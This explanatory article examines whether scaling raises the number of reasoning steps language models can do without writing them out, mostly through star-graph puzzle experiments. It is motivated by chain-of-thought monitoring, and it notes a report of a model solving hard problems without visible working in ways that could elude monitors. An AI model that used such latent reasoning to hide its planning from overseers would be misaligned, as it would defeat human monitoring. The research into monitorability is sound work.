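# Does scaling remove the limit on latent reasoning depth in language models?

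## What latent reasoning depth is and how scale might change it

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a language model does in its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) without writing it down as text. Its depth is the number of steps a model can complete this way before it has to answer, where each step depends on the result of the one before. In chain of thought, the model instead writes out its intermediate reasoning as text before answering. Models have become much better at most tasks as they have grown, so one might expect their latent depth to have grown too. This is hard to establish, partly because "scale" can refer to several different changes and "can reason to depth five" can refer to several different abilities.

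Whether scaling removes the limit on latent reasoning depth matters for overseeing AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual method, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why reading that text might work. A model may need to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task, or it may merely tend to do so. The need is harder to remove than the tendency, which a change in training can eliminate, but it lasts only while hard tasks require more reasoning than the model can do latently.

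### One forward pass

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. It computes a query and a key from each position's vector. The better an earlier position's key matches the current position's query, the more of that earlier position's content the layer mixes in. The mixing weights are softmax(qKᵀ/√d), where q is the query, K holds the keys, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately.

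After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. This run from the input to one output token is called a forward pass. To write a second token, the model appends the first to its input and runs again.

A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so it does a lot of computation in parallel but rather little in series. Layer 10 can use layer 9's output, but a result that first appears at layer 20 can reach layer 10 only through a token that the model emits and then takes as input on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to go through the written text at some point.

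### A three-step lookup, done both ways

Take a prompt with four facts, in this order: Ivo reports to Lena, Mara reports to Tom, Kai reports to Noor, Tom reports to Ivo. The question is who stands three levels above Mara. (The chain runs from Mara to Tom to Ivo to Lena.)

A model that writes out its reasoning needs only one lookup per pass. On the first pass, attention matches "Mara" in the question to "Mara" in the list and copies out her manager's name, Tom. "Tom" is now part of the input, so the second pass can look up his manager, Ivo, and the third can look up Ivo's manager, Lena. Real models also write filler words between the names, but these don't matter here. The same layers do every lookup, so a chain of twenty links would take more passes but no more layers.

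A model that must answer immediately has to produce "Lena" as its first token. Some early layers find Tom, but only as a pattern of activations partway up the stack, and those layers can't run again before the first token is produced. Later layers have to use that pattern as the query for a second lookup, and still later layers have to do the third. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so if it works through the chain this way, it needs a copy of the lookup machinery at three different depths, and each later copy must be able to use the output of the one before it.

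Writing out reasoning helps because each token gives the model another pass through its layers, even though the token itself holds little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits, compared with about 40,960 bits for an internal vector of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers.

Counting steps isn't quite the same as counting layers, though. While the last position is looking up Mara's manager, the position that holds "Tom reports to Ivo" can look back at the first fact and record that Tom's manager's manager is Lena. The next lookup then jumps two links, and the chain takes two rounds instead of three. Written steps bring no such saving in a very shallow network. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024)

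A one-layer transformer provably needs at least k written tokens for a k-step lookup, unless the product of its width, number of attention heads and numerical precision is at least on the order of N/k⁶ for an input of N tokens.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys the more general results. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that reasonably small circuits can solve when their depth stays constant however long the input gets. Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps enlarges the class, and more steps enlarge it further. These theorems are good reason to expect a limit for any fixed network, but because they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, they don't establish whether that limit is three steps or three hundred.

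Answering at once also lowers accuracy in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which the score of a model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when its training left out the intermediate steps. The cause of the drop is unclear. The network may have lacked the capacity to do the steps internally, or training may not have taught it to use the capacity it had.

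### Representing, discovering and executing a procedure

A network can represent a procedure if some setting of its weights would carry it out, which depends on the network's architecture and size. Whether training finds such weights also depends on many other factors, including the data, the optimiser and the feedback. Even when a model has learned a procedure, how far it can execute the procedure in one forward pass is a separate question, particularly on problems deeper than those it trained on.

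In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) reconcile earlier results that seemed to contradict each other by distinguishing whether a model can represent a procedure from whether it can discover that procedure in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported that transformers trained on next-token prediction failed completely to learn latent planning on a path-finding puzzle. Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep search problems and obtained near-perfect latent planning over at least 15 steps. Small networks can therefore represent deep procedures, but the mixture made these easier to discover, because a model could learn the shallow problems first and extend the same computation to the deeper ones.

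Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer (final-answer supervision). The reporting-line example shows why learning this way is hard. A network that has learned two of the three lookups answers Ivo, which is as wrong as Noor, so training gives little indication that the network is close. A model's discovery limit is the greatest depth at which it still learns a working strategy under these conditions.

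The execution limit is the greatest depth at which a model that already has the strategy can carry it out latently. It can be higher than the greatest depth at which a model can discover the strategy through training. In the same study, large models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, while models trained on five-step problems solved some problems at those depths. The network could evidently carry out eight steps, even though training directly on eight-step problems didn't produce the strategy.

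Failures are much harder to interpret than successes. If a model solves problems at some depth, its network can represent a procedure for solving them. But a model may fail because its particular training didn't produce such a procedure, even though its network could represent one.

### What "scale" can mean

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training sets. Extra parameters can go into more layers or into greater width (longer vectors at each position), and these affect serial computation very differently.

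*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two readable points, such as two written tokens. Length is measured in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, the depth is O(L(log T + log D)). Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly doubles the available depth, while doubling the width D adds about one round to each large sum.

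Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on serial depth for Google's Gemma 3 models rises from 4,490 operations in the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 in the version with 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times the parameters. Even a few lookups may take up much of that depth, because each one uses many elementary operations. The bound also limits only what a network could represent and doesn't measure what it learns in training. Parameters can also grow with no gain in depth. A mixture-of-experts model holds many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, and they find that such models likely have less serial depth than dense ones.

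More pretraining data adds no room for serial computation, but it could still help discovery, because a model that has learned a reliable lookup from ordinary text has less left to find when given a puzzle made of lookups. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is consistent with this. It links better reasoning without chain of thought to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better prediction of text, and to some changes of architecture.

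Comparing different sizes of model from one family shows the effect of scale more clearly than comparing unrelated models, though layers, width and parameters may still change together. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for internal representations of a later word, such as "accountant", that cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability to plan grew with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead on rhyming couplets. Planning ability also differs from latent reasoning depth, because a model can represent a future word without working through a chain of dependent steps to reach it.

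In its loosest sense, scale means a new model generation. Size, data and training methods may all have changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and an outsider can't tell which change caused any difference in latent reasoning depth. A new generation may also use a new architecture, such as one with recurrent depth, which adds serial steps without adding parameters by running the same layers several times before producing a token.

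### Three regimes for testing a model

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so any strategy the model learns must come from the training the experimenter designed. Xu and colleagues used a transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters and gave it 100,000 training puzzles per configuration. Models this small take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times, changing only the number of layers or only the width. Experiments on them can't show what a model gains from first being trained on a large part of the internet.

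Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on the puzzle. The experimenter still controls the depth of the training problems and can look for a discovery limit, although the model may have already learned part of the strategy in pretraining. The fine-tuned models were GPT-4o and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Because of cost, the larger models were trained on fewer puzzles, with 10,000 for the smaller Qwen models, 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter ones and 100 for GPT-4o.

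Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The experimenter puts a few solved examples in the prompt (three in this study) and asks for the next answer. This was the only option for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI did not offer public fine-tuning for it. The method measures what a model can already execute once the examples have made the task clear, not what the model could discover with further training. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the discovery limit because fine-tuning matched or beat few-shot prompting in every other large model they evaluated.

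The paper's main claim is that the greatest depth reached is three steps for tiny transformers trained from scratch, five for Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o after fine-tuning, and seven for GPT-5.4 with few-shot prompting. The method and the amount of training on the puzzle change along with the model, so these results don't isolate the effect of scale on depth.

Newer evidence seems to point to much faster growth, but it measures how long problems would take a student, not how many dependent steps they require. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests had got no further than about 6 minutes. Counting steps requires a task that fixes their number in advance and can't be solved in fewer.

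## Building a test that measures planning depth

A star graph puzzle fixes the length of the path a model has to work through. It may not fix the number of serial steps, because some strategies cover more than one edge per step.

A star graph has a start node and several equally long paths, or branches, leading out of it. The model reads the graph as a list of edges, followed by the start node and a target node at the end of one branch. It must then name the first node on the way to the target. The branch factor k is the number of branches, and the planning depth m is the number of edges from the start to the target. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the puzzle, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to measure planning depth.

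A graph with k branches of depth m has km edges and km + 1 nodes, so an experimenter can vary depth and size separately. Two branches of depth six need only 13 nodes, while ten branches of depth three need 31. If a model solves the 31-node graph but fails on the 13-node graph, the size of the graph can't be the reason.

### A puzzle with three branches

Take k = 3 and m = 3, and give the ten nodes random labels from 1 to 10. Suppose that the start is node 5 and the branches look like this:

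```
5 – 9 – 2 – 7
5 – 4 – 8 – 1
5 – 3 – 10 – 6
```

Node 1 is the target. To turn the graph into text, write each edge as a pair of labels, shuffle the pairs, and put the start and the target at the end:

```
3 10 , 8 1 , 5 9 , 2 7 , 4 8 , 10 6 , 5 4 , 9 2 , 5 3 ; 5 1 ;
```

Commas separate the edges. One semicolon closes the list of edges, and another marks the end of the input. Xu and colleagues gave puzzles in this form to their small transformer. Each label, comma and semicolon is one token, so this puzzle takes 30 tokens.

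The easiest way to solve it is to start at the target, node 1, which appears in only one pair, with 8. Node 8 also appears with 4, and 4 appears with the start node, 5, so the answer is 4.

That took two lookups, from 1 to 8 and from 8 to 4. A third, from 4 to 5, would only confirm that the search is complete. A model trained at a single depth can skip it, because the first node is always the same number of lookups from the target. In general, tracing back takes m − 1 lookups. The convention of calling m = 3 "three latent steps" counts the last edge too.

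With m = 2, the model can trace back with a single lookup, by finding the target in the list and copying the label next to it. Transformers learn to do this easily, and it involves no chain of dependent steps, so Xu and colleagues start at m = 3.

The model has to give only the first node because the rest of the path is trivial once it has that node. After 4, it only has to find the other edge that contains 4, then the other edge that contains 8. Each extra token would also give the model another forward pass, and the test is meant to measure what it can do in one.

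A model can't work out the answer by looking only near the start, because nodes 9, 4 and 3 each have exactly two edges and each lies on a branch that ends three edges from the start. If the branches had different lengths, a model could rule out a short wrong branch after one or two lookups and beat chance without tracing the others.

Shuffling the edges matters just as much. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained six-layer transformers on graphs with m = 4 and two to five branches, with 11 training runs per setting. In one version, the branches came in random order, but the edges within each branch stayed together in sequence. When the start and target came before the graph, every run solved this version, but none succeeded once Frydenlund shuffled all the edges. In the easier version, the first node always sits a fixed number of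 tokens before the target, so a model can find that node by its position without following any edges.

A model could also solve the puzzle by memorisation. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that has seen every possible order of the edges could learn which position in the text holds the answer for each order. It would still work on new labels. With k = 2 and m = 3 there are six edges and only 720 orders (46,080 if the two labels in a pair can also swap places). Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, so a success on that graph isn't conclusive. Three branches give 362,880 orders and four give about 479 million, so successes on those graphs are much better evidence that a model is following edges.

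### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted to know whether next-token prediction, the standard way of training language models, can teach a model to look ahead. They looked for the simplest task that requires looking ahead, and were not trying to measure depth. The 2026 paper *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* gives a similar reason for using star graphs. It describes them as having a single decision point and notes that any graph with junctions is a composition of star graphs.

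Their models had to write out the whole path from start to target. During training, a model predicting one node of the answer could see the correct nodes before it, a standard practice called teacher forcing. This makes most of the path very easy to predict. In the example above, a model that has to predict what follows 4 needs only the pair "4 8" and can ignore the target.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, because several edges lead out of the start. A model can therefore predict nearly every node in its training answers perfectly without learning how to choose a branch.

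Three models were trained on 200,000 puzzles: a 12-layer transformer and a Mamba network (a recurrent architecture), both trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. On graphs with five branches and m = 4, they found the right path 19.1%, 20.2% and 19.4% of the time, respectively; guessing a branch would give 20%. With two branches, they scored about 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To check that the models had learned the cheat, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first node. In nearly all cases the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. The exception was a graph with 20 branches, where the models hadn't learned to follow a branch reliably. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write the path backwards from the target. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most graphs, because the models could then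 find each node from the previous one with a single lookup.

The puzzle remained unlearnable when training dropped the rest of the path and, with it, the cheat. GPT-2 Large, trained to predict only the first node, scored 50.2% with two branches and 18.9% with five, which is still chance. Frydenlund found the same with smaller transformers. The cheat had made the later nodes useless as training signal, which left only the first node to learn from, and that wasn't enough even without the cheat.

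Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that the model gets all-or-nothing feedback on the first node, as in the reporting-line example. If a model must combine four operations in sequence, with ten candidates for each, perhaps only one of the 10,000 combinations earns any credit. They prove that, under certain assumptions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations.

The researchers acknowledge that those assumptions may well fail for this puzzle. Every step of the trace uses the same lookup, so a learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try. The puzzle also has parallel solutions that don't chain the lookups one by one. So the argument explains why deep puzzles could be hard to learn from the first node alone, but it doesn't predict the depth at which learning should stop.

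The shallowest graphs in these experiments had m = 4 (a path length of five in their notation, which counts nodes), so the results don't conflict with Xu and colleagues' report that a small transformer can succeed at m = 3. Next-token models still fail on deeper graphs. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that they scored about 20% on five-branch star graphs. Diffusion models, which don't have to write an answer from left to right, could solve the same puzzles, but only working backwards from the target gave them a robust learning signal.

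It's less clear that the failure has anything to do with planning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that models of the usual GPT type can learn the full-path version if training breaks it into smaller problems, even with the cheat available. In one experiment, models had to list each branch's first node together with its last node before answering. They learned to identify both sets of nodes and to sort one of them, but they usually couldn't match the pairs, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the pairs only requires following edges, not choosing between them. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing a branch from shuffled edges is the hard part, and warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search.

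Xu and colleagues see the lack of shortcuts as a strength because it leaves the cleanest case of a task that requires several steps. Both views can be right if "planning depth" means only the length of a chain of lookups. A model that fails at m = 6 has failed to connect two nodes six edges apart in a shuffled list of meaningless labels. It might do better if the items had meanings it already knew.

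The two positions are compatible. The puzzle is a clean test of chained lookups but a poor guide to planning in general.

### Strategies and their serial cost

Even as a count of lookups, m is accurate only if the model follows one edge at a time. The reasoning depth a strategy requires depends on how many rounds it needs, where a round is a set of lookups that can happen at once.

**Forward search** starts at node 5. The first round finds 9, 4 and 3, the second finds 2, 8 and 10, and the third finds 7, 1 and 6. The model must remember which first node each branch came from, so it can answer 4 when it reaches node 1. This takes m rounds and k parallel searches. Searching the branches one at a time avoids the parallel work but could take about km rounds. With two branches, a model can follow just one and choose the other by elimination if it doesn't find the target.

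**Backtracking** is the method from the worked example. It takes m − 1 rounds and follows only one branch.

**Searching from both ends** combines the two. One search moves outward from the start along every branch while another moves back from the target, and they meet after about m/2 rounds.

**Repeated doubling** first joins every edge to a neighbouring edge, making segments two edges long. Later rounds join those into segments of four edges, then eight, and so on. Connecting the target to its first node takes about log₂ m rounds, however many branches there are, but the model has to store segments from across the graph.

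| Strategy | Rounds | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 7 | m = 8 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward search, all branches at once | m | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Backtracking | m − 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Searching from both ends | m/2, rounded up | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Repeated doubling | log₂ m, rounded up | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

(These counts leave out the final comparison or read-out.)

Xu and colleagues consider only forward search and backtracking. They write that backtracking takes exactly m sequential steps, call it the most efficient strategy, and say that the star graph gives precise control over the number of steps required. This is true, to within one step, for a model that traces paths edge by edge, but the puzzle itself doesn't require a step for every edge. By doubling, a model could solve a graph of any depth from five to eight in three rounds.

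Some serial depth is unavoidable. For a closely related task of chained lookups, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that the minimum number of layers an efficient transformer needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of the chain's length. Transformers trained on the task matched this prediction. The serial work required therefore grows with the length of the path, but much more slowly than m.

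It is less clear whether a GPT-style model can use doubling on a shuffled star graph. Frydenlund wrote several strategies in RASP, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can implement. The backtracking program repeats its main loop m − 1 times, while the doubling program needs only about log₂ m repetitions, using the separator tokens to store partial results. But the doubling program requires every position to attend to the whole input, and GPT-style models are causal, meaning that no position can attend to later ones. Frydenlund's program for causal models takes a number of rounds proportional to m and needs different rules depending on whether the next edge comes earlier or later in the list.

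That doesn't rule out a faster causal program, since Frydenlund doesn't claim that any of these are optimal. In the worked example, "4 8" comes after "8 1", so the later position can join the two edges, as in the reporting-line example. A causal model can do more or less of this joining early on, depending on the order of the shuffled edges, so two puzzles with the same m may not be equally hard.

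Trained networks have used more than one of these strategies. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2025) reports path-joining in transformers without the causal restriction, while the attention patterns in Xu and colleagues' small causal transformer suggest backtracking. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5.4 in the same way. If it solves puzzles at m = 7, it has connected nodes seven edges apart, but it may have taken anywhere from three to seven rounds. Planning depth is therefore useful for comparing models on the same puzzle, but not for counting the serial steps inside them.

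### From accuracy to a measured depth

An accuracy of 70% is unimpressive with two branches and very good with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy into a score called skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing among the start's neighbours gives a skill of 0, and perfect accuracy gives a skill of 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. If a model knows the answer to some puzzles and guesses a neighbour on the rest, its skill is the share of puzzles whose answer it knows.

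Skill can also be negative, down to −1/(k − 1), and models can get negative scores for very different reasons. When k = 10 and m = 3, a model that picks any of the 31 nodes at random has an expected skill of about −0.08. A model that always traces back along the correct branch but stops one node too early scores lower, at −0.11. An experimenter has to look at the wrong answers to tell these models apart.

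A small positive skill might be luck, so Xu and colleagues apply a binomial test. If a model guesses among the k neighbours on N puzzles, the probability that it gets at least n right is

P(X ≥ n) = Σ C(N, i) (1/k)ⁱ (1 − 1/k)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i puzzles out of N. The model passes if this probability is at most 0.00001, or one in 100,000. With ten branches and 100 puzzles, guessing gives ten right answers on average, and the smallest passing score is 26. That is an accuracy of 26%, or a skill of (0.26 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.178.

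With two branches and 100 puzzles, a model needs 72 right answers to pass, a skill of 0.44. With 2,048 puzzles it needs 1,121, an accuracy of 54.7% and a skill of 0.095, so the larger test can detect a much weaker ability. A model that can solve one in five two-branch puzzles and guesses on the rest would have an accuracy of about 60%. It would pass the larger test almost every time and the smaller one about once in a hundred attempts.

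This affects the comparison between models, because Xu and colleagues used 2,048 test puzzles for the small transformer and the Qwen models but only 100 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, to save money. As a result, the most capable models needed the highest scores to pass. At m = 6 with ten branches and no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.17, which corresponds to 25 right answers out of 100, one fewer than it needed.

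The rule for combining results is more lenient. Xu and colleagues test each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and count a depth as reached if the model passes with any one of them. To find a discovery limit, they train a fresh copy of the model for each graph at m = 3, move on to m = 4 if at least one copy passes, and continue until none passes. Allowing five chances adds little risk of a false positive, since a model that guesses would still pass at a given depth at most once in 20,000 tries.

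But the rule can count a depth as reached when the model is far from mastering it. A model with 26% accuracy on ten-branch graphs and chance performance on all the others gets the same result as a model that solves every puzzle. The rule can also miss a weak ability that shows up across all five branch factors. If a model falls one correct answer short of the threshold on each, the rule counts five failures, although a model that was guessing would almost never score that well on all five.

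## Training small transformers from scratch

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, and it learned to solve puzzles of depth three but not of depth four. Versions with more layers, more attention heads or greater width also stopped at depth three.

### The set-up

The model follows the design of GPT-2, a causal transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 8 layers and vectors of width 128. Each layer has a single attention head, so it does one attention calculation, while most transformers do several in parallel. Each layer has about 12 × 128² parameters, so the 8 layers have roughly 1.6 million in total.

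For each choice of k and m, Xu and colleagues generated 2,048 validation puzzles and 2,048 test puzzles. They then generated 100,000 training puzzles, discarding any that matched a validation or test puzzle.

The loss is computed only on the first node on the path and an end marker after it. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave them. The researchers chose this training over reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write intermediate tokens.

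| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, without weight decay |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 1,024 puzzles |
| Dropout | 0.1 |
| Activation function | GELU |
| Passes over the training puzzles | up to 500 |

A full run is about 49,000 updates. Testing two depths with five branch factors takes ten such runs.

At m = 3, the models reached a skill of 1.00 with two, three, four and five branches, but −0.04 with ten. At m = 4, the scores for the same branch counts were 0.02, 0.03, 0.00, 0.00 and −0.07, all consistent with guessing or worse. The discovery limit for this model and training is therefore three.

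A success with two branches was already inconclusive because there are so few edge orders, and the small number of possible labellings is a second problem. The graph's seven nodes can be labelled in only 5,040 ways. With 100,000 training puzzles, practically every test graph also appears in training with its edges in a different order, so the model might have learned to recognise the graphs. With three branches there are about 1.8 million labellings, and the training set can cover at most 6% of them.

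### Two stages of learning

Xu and colleagues recorded loss and accuracy at every update, and the curves typically have two stages. In the first, the model learns to answer with an arbitrary neighbour of the start, which raises its accuracy on the validation puzzles to 1/k. This stage takes longer when there are more branches.

In the successful runs, accuracy then jumps from 1/k to nearly 100% as the validation loss drops sharply. Because the change is sudden, Xu and colleagues infer that the model finds the whole strategy at once rather than gradually.

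In the failed runs at m = 4, accuracy stays at 1/k. The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss begins to rise, because the model is memorising the training puzzles. The labels are random, so this memorisation doesn't help on a new puzzle. The next-token models that stayed at chance in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* show the same pattern, with a training loss that converged.

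Anyone repeating the experiment can use the loss to check what the model has learned. On a graph with k = 5 and m = 3, which has 16 nodes, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the nodes has a loss of ln 16, or 2.77, on the answer token. Once it spreads its probability evenly over only the five neighbours, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If the training loss falls well below 1.61 while validation accuracy is still 20%, the model is memorising.

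The two stages show whether a model fails at breadth or at depth. A model that never reaches 1/k accuracy hasn't learned to find the start's neighbours, which gets harder with more branches but doesn't involve following a path. If accuracy reaches 1/k and stays there, the model can find the neighbours but can't connect the right one to the target.

The model fails with ten branches at m = 3 because of the graph's breadth. A skill of −0.04 means an accuracy of about 6%, roughly halfway between guessing among all 31 nodes (3%) and guessing among the start's neighbours (10%). So this run doesn't show whether the model could have followed a three-edge path. Backtracking begins at the other end, so it doesn't require a list of the start's neighbours. The model probably learns the neighbours first because guessing among them is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

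### What the attention weights show

To find out how the successful models solved the puzzle, Xu and colleagues looked at attention from the last position in the input, where the model produces its answer. They took the attention that this position pays to labels in the edge list, added it up over all eight layers, and calculated the share that falls on the correct branch:

backtracking ratio = attention to labels on the correct branch's edges / attention to labels on all edges

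The ratio excludes attention to separators and to the start and target at the end of the prompt. In the earlier example with three branches, the edge list contains 18 labels, and six of them belong to the edges between node 1 and node 5. A model that attends evenly to all 18 has a ratio of 6/18, or 1/3. In general, even attention gives 1/k, and a model that traces back from the target should score well above that.

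At m = 4, where every model failed, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/k. The ten-branch model that failed at m = 3 also had a ratio close to 1/k. The models that solved m = 3 with three, four or five branches had ratios substantially above 1/k.

Attention maps for individual puzzles also show the order of the steps. In puzzles with four and five branches, the early layers attend to the target, and later layers attend to edges progressively nearer the start. The failed models don't show this pattern.

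The exception is the two-branch model at m = 3, which solved the puzzle with a ratio of 0.50. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch at random and decides by elimination. It would then follow the correct branch half the time, giving an average ratio of 0.50. But on any single puzzle its attention should favour one branch, and the attention maps for two branches show no discernible pattern. The model may be solving the puzzle at earlier positions, which the ratio doesn't measure, or it may recognise the 5,040 graphs.

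Attention weights are only moderately good evidence of a strategy. They show which positions a model reads from, but not whether that information affects its answer. A high ratio could also arise if the model found the right branch by joining edges at earlier positions and then attended to that branch at the end. A low ratio is ambiguous too, because a parallel search from the start would spread attention evenly, as would having no strategy. The layer-by-layer order in the maps is better evidence, since backtracking predicts that order specifically. A stronger test would be to replace the activations partway up the network with those from a puzzle with a different target and see whether the answer switches to the matching branch.

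Other work makes backtracking more plausible. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes reverse reasoning from the target in two-layer transformers with one head per layer, on graphs with k = 2 and m = 2. An 8-layer, 8-head transformer had qualitatively identical attention patterns on graphs with k = 5 and m = 4. An important difference from Xu and colleagues' training is that these models learned to predict the next two tokens at every step instead of one, so the training signal for the first node also included the node after it.

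### Enlarging the model

If the small transformer fails at m = 4 because it is too small, a larger one should succeed. Xu and colleagues tried seven variants, changing the number of layers, the number of heads or the width and leaving the other two at their defaults. These are the skill scores, some of them grouped, with approximate parameter counts worked out from the dimensions:

| Model | Parameters | m = 3, k = 2, 3, 4, 5 | m = 3, k = 10 | m = 4, k = 2 to 4 (range) | m = 4, k = 5 | m = 4, k = 10 |
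|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.6M | all 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 16 layers | 3.1M | all 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| 32 layers | 6.3M | all 1.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 2 heads | 1.6M | all 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 4 heads | 1.6M | 0.93, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.04 to 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 8 heads | 1.6M | 1.00, 0.75, 1.00, −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
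| Width 256 | 6.3M | all 1.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Width 512 | 25M | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.00 to 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

Going from 8 layers to 16 or 32 made no difference at m = 3 and produced no successes at m = 4. This is the most informative of the three changes because extra layers give the model room for more serial steps. Backtracking at m = 4 takes only one more lookup than at m = 3, and the 32-layer model has 24 more layers than the 8-layer model.

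Models with two attention heads did about as well as models with one. Four heads did slightly worse at m = 3, and eight did clearly worse, with a skill of 0.75 on three branches and complete failure on five. Adding heads doesn't make a GPT-2-style model larger, because the heads split the same width. With eight heads, each has only 16 numbers for matching a label, which may be why the model did worse.

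**Width.** A width of 256 did not change the results. The largest model, with a width of 512, failed on five branches at m = 3, which the default model had solved perfectly.

The two new failures on five branches differ in how much the models learned. The eight-head model's skill of −0.01 is an accuracy of about 19%, so it had learned to pick neighbours but got no further. The widest model was right only about 10% of the time and apparently never learned to pick neighbours. None of the wider or deeper models solved ten branches either. Xu and colleagues attribute the default model's failure on ten branches to limited capacity, but if so, a sixteenfold increase in parameters should have helped at least a little. Difficulty in training seems more likely, and they suggest that enlarging the model may cause optimisation problems.

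The same reading applies to the 40 scores at m = 4. All eight models with ten branches, and four of the eight with five branches, scored much lower than they would have by guessing among the neighbours, so those 12 runs look like failures of breadth. The evidence for a limit on depth comes from the other 28, which reached the second stage and failed there.

### What the enlargements rule out

The results show that neither too few layers alone nor too little width alone explains why the default model failed at m = 4. Scaling layers and width together, as developers normally do, might still help, as might going far beyond 25 million parameters. The smallest model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned has about 280 times that many parameters.

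These results also don't rule out a better training recipe. The paper lists one learning rate for all the from-scratch models, although larger networks often need a different one. It also gives only one score per setting, and scores on this puzzle can depend heavily on the random seed. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports eight runs of the same diffusion model that differed only in their seeds, and some solved the star graph while others stalled. Bad luck probably doesn't explain all 28 second-stage failures, though. If each run had a 10% chance of success, all 28 would fail only about 5% of the time.

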